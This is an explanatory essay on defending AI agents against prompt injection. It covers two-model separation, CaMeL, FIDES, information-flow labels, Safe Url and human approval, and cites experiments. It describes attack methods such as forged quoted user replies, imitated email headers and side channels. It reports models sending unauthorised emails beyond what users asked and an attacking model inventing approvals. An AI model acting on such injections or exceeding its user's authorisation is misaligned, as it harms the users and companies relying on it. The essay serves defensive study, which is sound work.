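He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes applications harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also treats whatever the user types as trusted, including text that an attacker has persuaded the user to paste in.

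Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a more basic flaw. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so an injection in them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there without ever seeing the address. In the accounts department, the privileged model would ask the software to pay the account stored in $VAR3, which would contain the stranger's account number.

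Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a special case of the two-model pattern, called map-reduce, that limits what the quarantined model can return. In their example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to an accounts department. The quarantined model reads each file separately and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still end up in the email, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

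Another of their patterns, context minimization, protects against attacks by the user. If a customer asks a chatbot for the price of a car and adds text meant to get a large discount, the software turns the request into a database query. It then deletes the customer's message, so the added text never reaches the model that writes the reply.

### What separation achieved in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) measured the effect of dividing an email assistant in two. They took 22,899 injections from an earlier public challenge, in which contestants had tried to make an assistant send unauthorised emails. Of these, 649 worked against a single agent running on GPT-5-mini.

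Cheng and Tsao then split the job between two agents, a reader and an actor. The reader sees the emails and writes summaries, but has no tool for sending email. The actor can send email but sees only the summaries. They also tested structured summaries with separate fields for the sender, subject, content and required actions.

| Set-up | Successful attacks out of 649 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
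| One agent, structured summaries | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, unstructured summaries | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured summaries | 0 | 0% |

These figures probably exaggerate the improvement over a single agent. Cheng and Tsao selected the 649 attacks because each had worked, and some would probably have failed on a second attempt even with no defence. But that can't easily explain the difference between 92 successes and 2, so separating the agents clearly helped more than structuring the summaries.

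The software guarantees only that the reader can't send email. The actor can still send it, and it reads text that the reader wrote after seeing the attack. Willison's pattern forbids the actor from reading such text. In the full set-up, content from 63.7% of the injections still reached the summaries. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive the summary and persuade the actor, so they overstate their result when they claim that the defence holds no matter how convincing an injection is.

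### Labels that follow the data

To stop a payment to the stranger, the software needs a record that the account number came from an email. Information-flow control provides this record by attaching labels to data and updating them as the data are copied or combined. It then blocks any use that the labels forbid. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes integrity labels, which record how trustworthy data are, from confidentiality labels, which record how sensitive data are. Integrity labels are used to stop untrusted data from influencing important actions, and confidentiality labels to keep secrets from people who shouldn't see them.

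In the simplest scheme, data are either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything computed from both is untrusted, written T ⊔ U = U. For confidentiality, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels each piece of data with a list of the people who may read it. Only people on both sources' lists may read something computed from two sources.

Suppose the accounts staff and supplier A may read A's prices, and the accounts staff and supplier B may read B's. If the assistant makes a table comparing the two, the permitted readers are

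{staff, A} ∩ {staff, B} = {staff}

The software can then refuse to email the table to either supplier. It only has to compare the recipient with a list, so it does not need to interpret the email.

The method is cautious because the software can't tell which parts of a prompt influenced the model's words. If a model has read A's prices and then writes "thank you for your message" to B, the software normally has to treat the thank-you note as secret too.

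### CaMeL: turning the request into a program

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), the Google DeepMind system that Willison described in 2025, combines such labels with his two-model pattern. A capability here is a label on a value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the label records where the value came from and who may read it. In Hardy's proposal, a capability is instead a permission to use a file.

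The privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For the clerk's request, the program might look like this:

```
for email in get_unread_emails():
    invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Find the amount, due date and bank account", email)
    if invoice.due_date <= today():
        schedule_payment(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
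```

A purpose-built interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It tracks which values came from which others, so it labels everything in `invoice` as derived from an email. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short piece of code that accepts or rejects the call based on the values and their labels.

The company could let `get_unread_emails` run at any time, but let `schedule_payment` run only if the account is in the verified set *V*. The honest supplier's account is in *V*, so that payment goes ahead. The stranger's email may fool the quarantined model into returning the stranger's account number, but that number is not in *V*, so the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the clerk.

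If the policy required the account number to come from a trusted source, it would block the honest supplier too, because both numbers came from emails. The program could look up the account in the company's records under the supplier's name, but the name also comes from the email, so a strict labelling scheme would still mark the result as untrusted. So somebody has to decide that any account in *V* is acceptable, whatever led the program to choose it.

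Even with that decision, the stranger's email can cause the company to overpay a real supplier, because the amount also comes from the email. To prevent this, the company would need another policy, such as one that compares each amount with a purchase order.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads that text. It also guarantees that no tool call runs unless the policy for that tool allows it. Both guarantees hold no matter how the stranger words the email, as long as the user's request is honest, the labels and policies are right, and the interpreter has no bugs.

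The guarantees do not cover the accuracy of text. If the clerk asks for a summary, an injection can make the quarantined model write a false one. The guarantees also leave side channels, which reveal information indirectly. Suppose a program opens a supplier's web page only when an invoice is above $10,000. The supplier can learn something about the invoice from whether the visit happens, even though the program never sends the amount. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system.

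On AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same model without protection. No injections of the kinds CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues report these results, which come from CaMeL's developers. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and he liked that it did not rely on more AI. CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points in task completion is small compared with the loss from PIGuard, the classifier that nearly halved task completion when Nasr and colleagues added it to Meta SecAlign. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the tasks, as tests of a similar Microsoft system show.

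### FIDES: letting the planner look

CaMeL's program can branch on a value, but the model that wrote the program can't read an email and add a new step in response. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also hides untrusted data behind names, but it is more flexible because its planning model can inspect a hidden value. After that, the software marks everything the planner does as untrusted and refuses any consequential action, such as a payment.

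FIDES can also give the planner a small amount of untrusted information without removing all its privileges. The planner can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, for example on whether an email contains a meeting request. The software labels the answer as untrusted but also records that it carries only one bit of information. A company could decide that one bit is too little to carry an injected command and let the planner act on the answer. An attacker may still be able to control the answer, so this is safe only if both answers lead to acceptable actions.

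Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 genuine successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none with the policies on. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
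| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In banking, the environment most like the accounts department, FIDES completed about half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Once the planner has read the file, the software blocks the payment, as the designers intended.

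A better model would help only up to a point. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, because o1 was better at working with hidden values. But in 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads, so FIDES could be expected to complete only about 56% of them under these policies. It was already close to that limit with GPT-4o. The yes-or-no answers might have raised the limit, but Costa and colleagues did not use them in this test.

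No injections succeeded, but that result depends partly on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels fitted the attacks in the test. A company has to work out for itself which data an outsider can write. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It never read the subject lines, which were untrusted. Instead, it judged a transaction suspicious by its amount, which counted as trusted, and changed the password. Anyone who sends money to an account chooses the amount, so labelling amounts as trusted could give an outsider some control over the agent.

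Costa and colleagues also define precisely what FIDES guarantees about secrets. Call two sets of stored data *d*₁ and *d*₂ equivalent if they differ only in their secret parts. Suppose the agent carries out a particular sequence of steps, and let *g* be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. The guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that

if *d*₁ and *d*₂ are equivalent, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) are equivalent

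An outsider who sees only the public parts therefore learns nothing about the secrets from the results of those steps. But the definition holds the sequence of steps fixed, so if a secret affects *which* steps the agent takes, an outsider who can observe them may learn something about it, as with the supplier's web page. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because a stronger guarantee would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

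### Attackers who know the defence

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested defences like CaMeL and FIDES mostly on fixed lists of attacks, a method that made earlier defences look much stronger than they were. The danger is smaller for these defences, because a policy that checks an account number against a list gives the same result however the email is worded. But a fixed list of attacks may not reveal a missing policy, a wrong label or a bug in the interpreter.

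An adaptive attack was tested on Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary software enforces the rules, but a language model writes them for each task and can loosen them as results come in. The attack targeted this model by describing the harmful action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised.

Averaged over three AgentDojo environments, Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attacks, so it was probably a weak test. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. They tested only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one handwritten attack. They also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own tools on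 this kind of defence. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many language model calls.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) assumes that an attacker fully controls an agent that can run commands on a computer. A planner proposes each action, a policy gate accepts or rejects it, an executor carries out accepted actions, and an auditor reviews the records. The gate is ordinary software, so an attacker can't override its policy with persuasive text.

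With no controls, 98.3% of the attempts to get a dangerous command past the rules succeeded. The gate and its related checks reduced this to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a command can access, reduced it to 7.7%. The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

An attack success rate of 7.7% is high, given that the text of an email can't change how the gate applies its rules. Commands are hard to check because the same action can be written in many ways, and the gate's rules did not recognise them all. A payment request has only a few fields, so a rule for it can be much simpler and more complete.

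Jing's tests also exposed a mistake in how the system handled approvals. An early version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an attacker could get approval for a harmless file and then replace it. This is like letting somebody change the account number on a payment after a manager has approved it. Jing's solution ties each approval to the exact contents of the file and lets the executor use each approval only once.

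### A deployed example: OpenAI's Safe Url

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard against one kind of theft, in which an attacker gets an agent to open a web address that contains private data. OpenAI rejected allowing only well-known sites because many of them can redirect a visitor elsewhere, and people would learn to ignore frequent warnings about other sites.

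OpenAI instead uses an index of public web addresses, collected by a program that has no access to users' conversations. The agent may open an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. An address with a supplier's secret prices added to the end won't be there unless somebody has published it. If an address isn't in the index, the software prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

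OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls this safeguard Safe Url and describes it as protection for when an attacker has already convinced the model. The paper compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI also uses Safe Url for pages that its Atlas browser agent opens, and for searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool.

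OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. The page may still contain false information or further injections. An agent can also leak information through the order in which it opens public pages, as in the attack on Claude that used an alphabetical directory. If the index already contained every page of such a directory, checking each address separately would not stop the agent from spelling out a name. Explicit secrecy does not cover indirect leaks like this one.

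### What these designs cost

Much of the cost comes from tasks that the user does not fully specify. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a set of more open-ended tasks, some of which require the agent to follow helpful instructions that it finds along the way. Nearly all the defences that had done almost perfectly on older tests struggled with them. *AutoDojo* (2026) classified AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open:

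| What the user's request leaves open | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Which actions to take | 12 |
| Details of the actions, such as a recipient or an amount | 30 |
| Nothing | 18 |

*AutoDojo* reports that CaMeL blocked every attack on AgentDyn but completed no tasks, regardless of the model used. An agent that did nothing would get the same scores. CaMeL needs a large set of policies written for each group of tasks, so the result is not entirely the fault of its design. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because of this requirement.

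*DRIFT* (2025) found the same weakness on a smaller scale, with CaMeL completing none of six open-ended tasks from AgentDojo. *DRIFT* presents a rival defence, whose developers chose the six tasks by hand, but one would expect this result when the agent can't extend its plan.

A planner can try to write a plan that covers everything the agent might encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the next click depends on what appears. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about 5 calls and 52 lines for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Each plan also had about 40 branches, and an attacker who controls what the agent sees can try to influence which branch it takes.

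Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who had worked on application security for two decades, said asking ordinary users to think about security policies made him "deeply nervous". Detailed policies can express rules that simple labels can't, but *SPA* notes that the guarantee then depends on every tool's policy being correct and complete. If the accounts department added a tool for issuing refunds and forgot to give it a policy, the check on ordinary payments would not stop a fraudulent refund.

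In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual comparison overstates how much these defences limit an agent's usefulness. The defences can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but the tests require the protected agent to finish without help. In practice, a person often has to approve an unprotected agent's important actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how many approvals each agent needs. Labels reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed, because the software could identify some actions as safe.

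They also built an agent called Prudentia, which extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the policies so that it can avoid actions the software would block. Prudentia can ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each resulting action. For example, the user can approve an email containing a ten-item to-do list once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who approves an email without spotting an injection would let through everything the injection asks for. The approval counts are based on the assumption that nobody is attacking and the user always says yes, so they measure how much work the design saves but not how well people catch attacks.

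### How far such designs are in use

Companies already use the simpler measures. OpenAI's Safe Url and Lockdown Mode and Anthropic's limits on which pages Claude can open restrict what a deceived model can send out. Kolluri and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use tool and GitHub Copilot rely on a person to confirm important actions, such as deleting files or running code.

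Full information-flow control seems much less common. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (May 2025) still described CaMeL as an academic prototype and listed machine-checked proofs of its security as future work. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES. Developers can add some other systems, including Progent, to an existing agent without rewriting it, so installing them is not the main obstacle to their adoption.

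Assigning the labels may be harder. A company has to decide how far to trust each mailbox, database field and shared document, and update those decisions as its systems change. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating them as untrusted would be safer, but a forgotten label could then stop the accounts assistant from paying a genuine invoice.

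## What if the injected text is a false claim and not a command?

A label can show that an account number came from an email, but not whether the number is right. So an attacker who can't get a model to obey an order may still deceive it with a false claim. The stranger can write "our bank details have changed, and your manager has approved it", and the assistant may redirect the payment while trying to do what the clerk asked.

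### Attacks that read like business email

According to OpenAI, an early attack could be as simple as adding direct instructions to a Wikipedia article that an agent would visit. As models got better at ignoring such instructions, attackers borrowed from social engineering, the manipulation of people through deceit. OpenAI gives a 2025 example, reported by outside researchers, of an email that reads like a colleague's follow-up about a company restructuring. Most of the tasks it lists are routine, but one leads the assistant to send an employee's name and address to an outside website, which the email calls a compliance system. The email also claims that the assistant is fully authorised to do this. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about the process for new employees.

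That figure comes from one email and one request, so it is not a general success rate. The email still contains instructions, although they resemble the work the user had asked about. OpenAI says that filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because spotting one becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", often without the necessary context. A filter can't determine from the stranger's email whether the manager approved anything, and the same sentence would be true in a genuine email.

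### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this kind of deception will make up a growing share of prompt injection, and that separating instructions from data does not address it. They analyse it with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its context as well as its content. For example, a patient's test results may go to their doctor but not to their employer.

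Each norm has five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from information to actions, so they can describe the request to change a supplier's bank details:

| Parameter | What it specifies | What the email claims or implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is making the request | A regular supplier |
| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action | The same supplier, at its new bank |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The supplier, which is owed the money |
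| Information type | What data or action is involved | A routine update of bank details |
| Transmission principle | On what authority the action may happen | The manager's approval |

If every entry in the last column were true, the assistant would be right to update the account. But in the fraud, the stranger is both the sender and the receiver, and the manager has approved nothing. The attack works by giving the assistant false information on these points.

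An attacker can also leave the parameters alone and try to influence the judgement that follows. In an email, the attacker could give their real identity and not claim to have approval, but argue that the company will lose an important client if it delays. A third option is to combine a request the user has authorised with one the user has not, so that the agent carries out both.

### The trade-off between fraud and refusal

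Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a limit on what any agent can do about false claims. Let *w*⁺ be a state of the world in which the supplier really has changed banks and the manager really has approved it. Let *w*⁻ be a state in which a stranger invented both claims. By the time the agent decides, it has some verified information *z* and some unverified information *u*, and its observation is the pair

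*O*(*w*) = (*z*(*w*), *u*(*w*))

Suppose the two states produce the same observation, so *O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻). The agent's decision can depend only on what it observes, so it must act with the same probability *q* in both. It then carries out the attack with probability *q* and wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *q*. These always add up to 1:

*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same decision on the same observation gets one of the two cases wrong every time.

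Suppose the accounts department receives 20 genuine changes of bank details a month and two fraudulent ones that look just like them. If the assistant acts on 10% of such emails, it blocks 18 of the genuine changes and carries out one fraud every five months on average. Reducing that rate to 1% would cut this to one fraud every 50 months but block nearly all the genuine changes.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works, so it would apply equally to a much better model or to a clerk reading the same email. The algebra is trivial, and the theorem applies only where such pairs of states exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say explicitly that it does not show that they exist in every deployment. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control, and which norm applies. If a trusted check, such as a phone call to the supplier, gives different results in the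 two states, it removes the ambiguity and the theorem no longer covers that pair.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also show that the limit persists if every available method of checking leaves at least one action with an indistinguishable pair. This condition is fairly easy to meet because checking takes time and money. A company that phones to confirm every new bank account may not phone about every claimed delivery problem, so an attacker could still invent a delivery problem. They also predict, but do not prove, that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents become more autonomous.

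### What the experiments found

To test how current models and defences handle such claims, they generated 4,200 pairs of business emails addressed to a user with an email assistant. The bodies of the two emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which claimed in one version that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply and said in the other only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version used the typical vocabulary of injections.

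Two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email with the false claim than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These results are not surprising, because whether a claim of authority is false depends on what the user authorised, and the classifiers were given only the email, which is how many companies use them.

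The next experiment varied what the user had asked for. Some users asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. Others asked it to reply where needed. The table compares Llama 3.3 70B with Meta SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection:

| What the user asked for | Claim of authority in the email | Llama sent a reply | SecAlign sent a reply |
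|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | No | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | Yes | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies allowed | No | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies allowed | Yes | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign exceeded the user's request much more often than the model it was built from. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training taught it to resist the wording of typical injections, which these emails lacked. But the false claim itself raised the rate by only three or four percentage points in either model, so most of the unauthorised replies came from the models' failure to stay within the user's request rather than from the claim.

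SecAlign was also worse at reporting attacks. Neither model sent an email in response to any of 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public challenge. But when the user asked them to flag suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in only 0.67% of cases when it received the original emails with false claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had another copy of the model rewrite the emails, using feedback on which claims the assistant had believed. This attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, and its first email worked 61.4% of the time.

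The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it below the new email, as if it were part of an existing conversation. In one scenario, the original email said that a colleague had cleared the assistant to confirm attendance at a training course. The assistant pointed out that it had no such instruction from the user. After two unsuccessful revisions, the attacker forged a casual reply in which the user mentioned that such confirmations went out automatically. The assistant treated this as the user's own words and sent the confirmation. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 92.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

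These rates probably overstate the risk to payments. The assistant had instructions to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user, and most of the replies were harmless confirmations. A model might be more careful with money.

Attacks that relied only on persuasion were harder to carry out. They rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that number with caution because the attacking model sometimes broke its rules and invented an approval.

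Two further experiments involved no deception. In 300 conversations, a user let the assistant handle one kind of request from a colleague, who later asked for something else. For example, a finance director told the assistant to pull standard reports for a colleague, who then asked it to approve an expense. When the request outside that permission was the colleague's first, the three models tested carried it out 29.9% to 36.2% of the time. When it followed one to ten legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-5.4. The models still carried out over 90% of the permitted requests. A record of normal requests therefore helps a model recognise unusual ones, but an attacker who can influence that record could use it to make a later request look normal.

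In 100 other scenarios, a colleague's email contained an authorised internal task and a request to write to an outsider, which the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed their sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Such a rule takes only one sentence, so it is well worth adding. But these emails contained no false claim that the user had signed off, and the forged replies suggest that such a claim could get around the rule.

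### False data that looks like a record

An assistant's software usually puts the sender's address next to each email in the prompt, and the model relies on it to know who sent the message. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can forge this information. The body of an email can imitate the layout in which the software presents emails, so that the model sees a second email from somebody the user trusts. An ordinary parser would treat the imitation as part of the body, but a language model has no exact rule for where the body ends, so even a rough imitation can mislead it.

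Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2 in a version of the AgentDojo office tasks. Against the agent with no added defence, ordinary injections, which try to give the agent orders, succeeded in 0.2% of 935 cases, while attacks with forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 cases. The model's developers had probably trained it against attacks like the older, ordinary injections, so part of this gap may close once they train it against forged data as well.

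Most added defences helped only partly. Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the forged data. Adding random codes to the names of data fields, so that an attacker couldn't imitate the names, reduced the attack success rate to 28.7% with little loss of utility. Only CaMeL's strictest mode, which tracks every influence of untrusted data, stopped all 108 attacks, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1% of the attacks through, which Choi and colleagues traced to a bug that removed labels from some data.

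### Checking the claim

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend that the model reason about context while a separate layer of software verifies claims. One way to verify a claim is with a digital signature. The manager's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact text of an approval. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if the text has changed. Payment software that accepts only signed approvals can ignore an unsigned claim that "your manager has approved it".

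A signature proves which key signed a message, but not that the message is true. If a fraudster has broken into a supplier's computer, a message giving the fraudster's account number may carry the supplier's signature. If the manager believed a fraudulent email, the approval will be validly signed but mistaken. Signatures therefore establish the sender in the table above and whether an approval exists, but not whether the new account belongs to the supplier.

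The company can check other claims against its own records. The payment system can show whether the manager approved a change, and the sent mail folder can show whether the user wrote the reply quoted in an email. Checking sent mail would have exposed the forged conversations in the experiment. But somebody still has to call a supplier to confirm its new bank account, because that information comes from the supplier and no internal record can confirm it.

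A model can have access to the evidence and still take a harmful action. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks in which a fact on one of the pages made the requested action harmful. When the task required visiting that page, agents running on a DeepSeek model received the fact before deciding in every run, but they still took the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. When the fact was in an email that the task did not require them to open, they almost never opened it. The software should therefore run the check itself and refuse the payment if the check fails.

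Some actions have nothing definite to check. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) put strict rules on every tool call, which eliminated data theft and unauthorised changes in its tests. Under one of its attack settings, 23.1% of episodes still ended in a permitted action with false or harmful content, such as an untrue report. Checking the details of the tool call more closely would not have helped, because they were within the rules. The damage was minor on the paper's scale, since only low-risk tools could still be abused this way. An accounts assistant that writes a false summary of the day's invoices could do more harm if a clerk relies on the summary to release payments.

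### Asking the user

Many agents ask the user for approval before taking an important action. This works if the user reads the request and knows something the agent doesn't. But users often stop reading the requests, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. At one point, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

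An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made it the default in place of manual approval for most individual and team plans. Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Still, the drop over the course of a session is what we would expect from fatigue. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they seem to pay more attention to occasional, larger decisions.

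Fatigue also leads people to switch off the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do.

People are also bad at noticing that an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people complete realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents that an attacker had manipulated. With only a warning at the start, 8.6% reported anything unusual. A reminder next to every answer raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the user at the suspicious output raised it to 25.0%. Participants with technical expertise did no better than the others.

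A clearer approval request helps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Injected text leads the agent to put the full invoice data in the file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong. The researchers tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

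| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

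Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Hossain and colleagues could not establish that stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals further, because their estimate ranged from a reduction of 19.7 percentage points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions in a test where half the requests were unsafe. People who see one unsafe request among hundreds of safe ones would probably do worse.

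The company should therefore ask for approval rarely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) notes that every request about a routine action leaves reviewers with less attention for dangerous ones. It also found only moderate agreement between reviewers on which of 125 agent actions were risky, so even attentive reviewers will disagree. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Code showed 84% fewer approval requests when it approved actions automatically inside a sandbox.

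It also matters whom the software asks and what that person sees. If the clerk sees only the assistant's account of the email, they have the same information whether the claim is true or false, so the theorem applies to them too. In Choi and colleagues' attacks on coding agents, the agents asked before running the attacker's command, but explained it with the same forged claim that had misled them. A useful request would show the old and new account numbers, identify the source of the change as an unverified email, and require the result of a call to the supplier. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill add in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) that the agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and that the approval must cover one exact payee and amount, as European payment rules already require for remote payments.

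A second model in the clerk's place would not get tired, but it could still be deceived. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent tried to get another to approve its requests. The second agent approved them 27% of the time when the conversation contained no false claim, and 40% to 44% when it did. The conversations may have differed in other ways, so the false claims may not explain the whole gap.

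### Does isolating untrusted text avoid the problem?

A system that never lets an unverified claim influence an action sets *q* to zero for that action. It blocks every request that depends on such a claim, whether the request is an attack or genuine. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real and the assistant ignores everything in the email, the employee doesn't get the refund.

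Older tests largely hid this drawback. According to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something, and the outside content in such tests rarely contains helpful instructions. A defence can therefore score well by ignoring every instruction in that content. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested six injection defences on tasks in which the agent needed some of the information it came across and had to ignore the rest. All six made agents less likely to follow irrelevant instructions, but mostly by suppressing outside content in general, including clues the agents needed to finish the task.

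How much this matters depends on how many of a company's tasks rest on claims that it can't easily verify. For supplier payments the answer is probably few, since only the 20 or so changes of bank details each month need a call to the supplier. The problem is harder for an assistant that answers a manager's general correspondence, because nearly everything it might do depends on claims in emails, and nobody is going to phone every sender to check them.

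## Where does the comparison between models and people hold, and where does it fail?

An email that makes a false claim about a supplier can deceive a clerk as easily as a model, and a call to the supplier exposes the claim in either case. This suggests that developers could secure an agent simply by giving it the controls a company would put on an employee in the same job. How well that works depends on whether each control relies on something people have and models lack.

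### An agent as an employee

In a March 2026 OpenAI essay, Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu compare an AI agent to a customer-service worker. Some customers tell the worker that a refund never arrived, or threaten harm if they don't get one. The employer's software caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human agent should have in a similar situation, and to implement those.

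The essay also predicts that a "maximally intelligent AI model" will resist social engineering better than a person, though using one may not always be feasible or affordable. The advice holds even if the prediction is wrong, because a cap on refunds limits the loss no matter how easily the worker is fooled.

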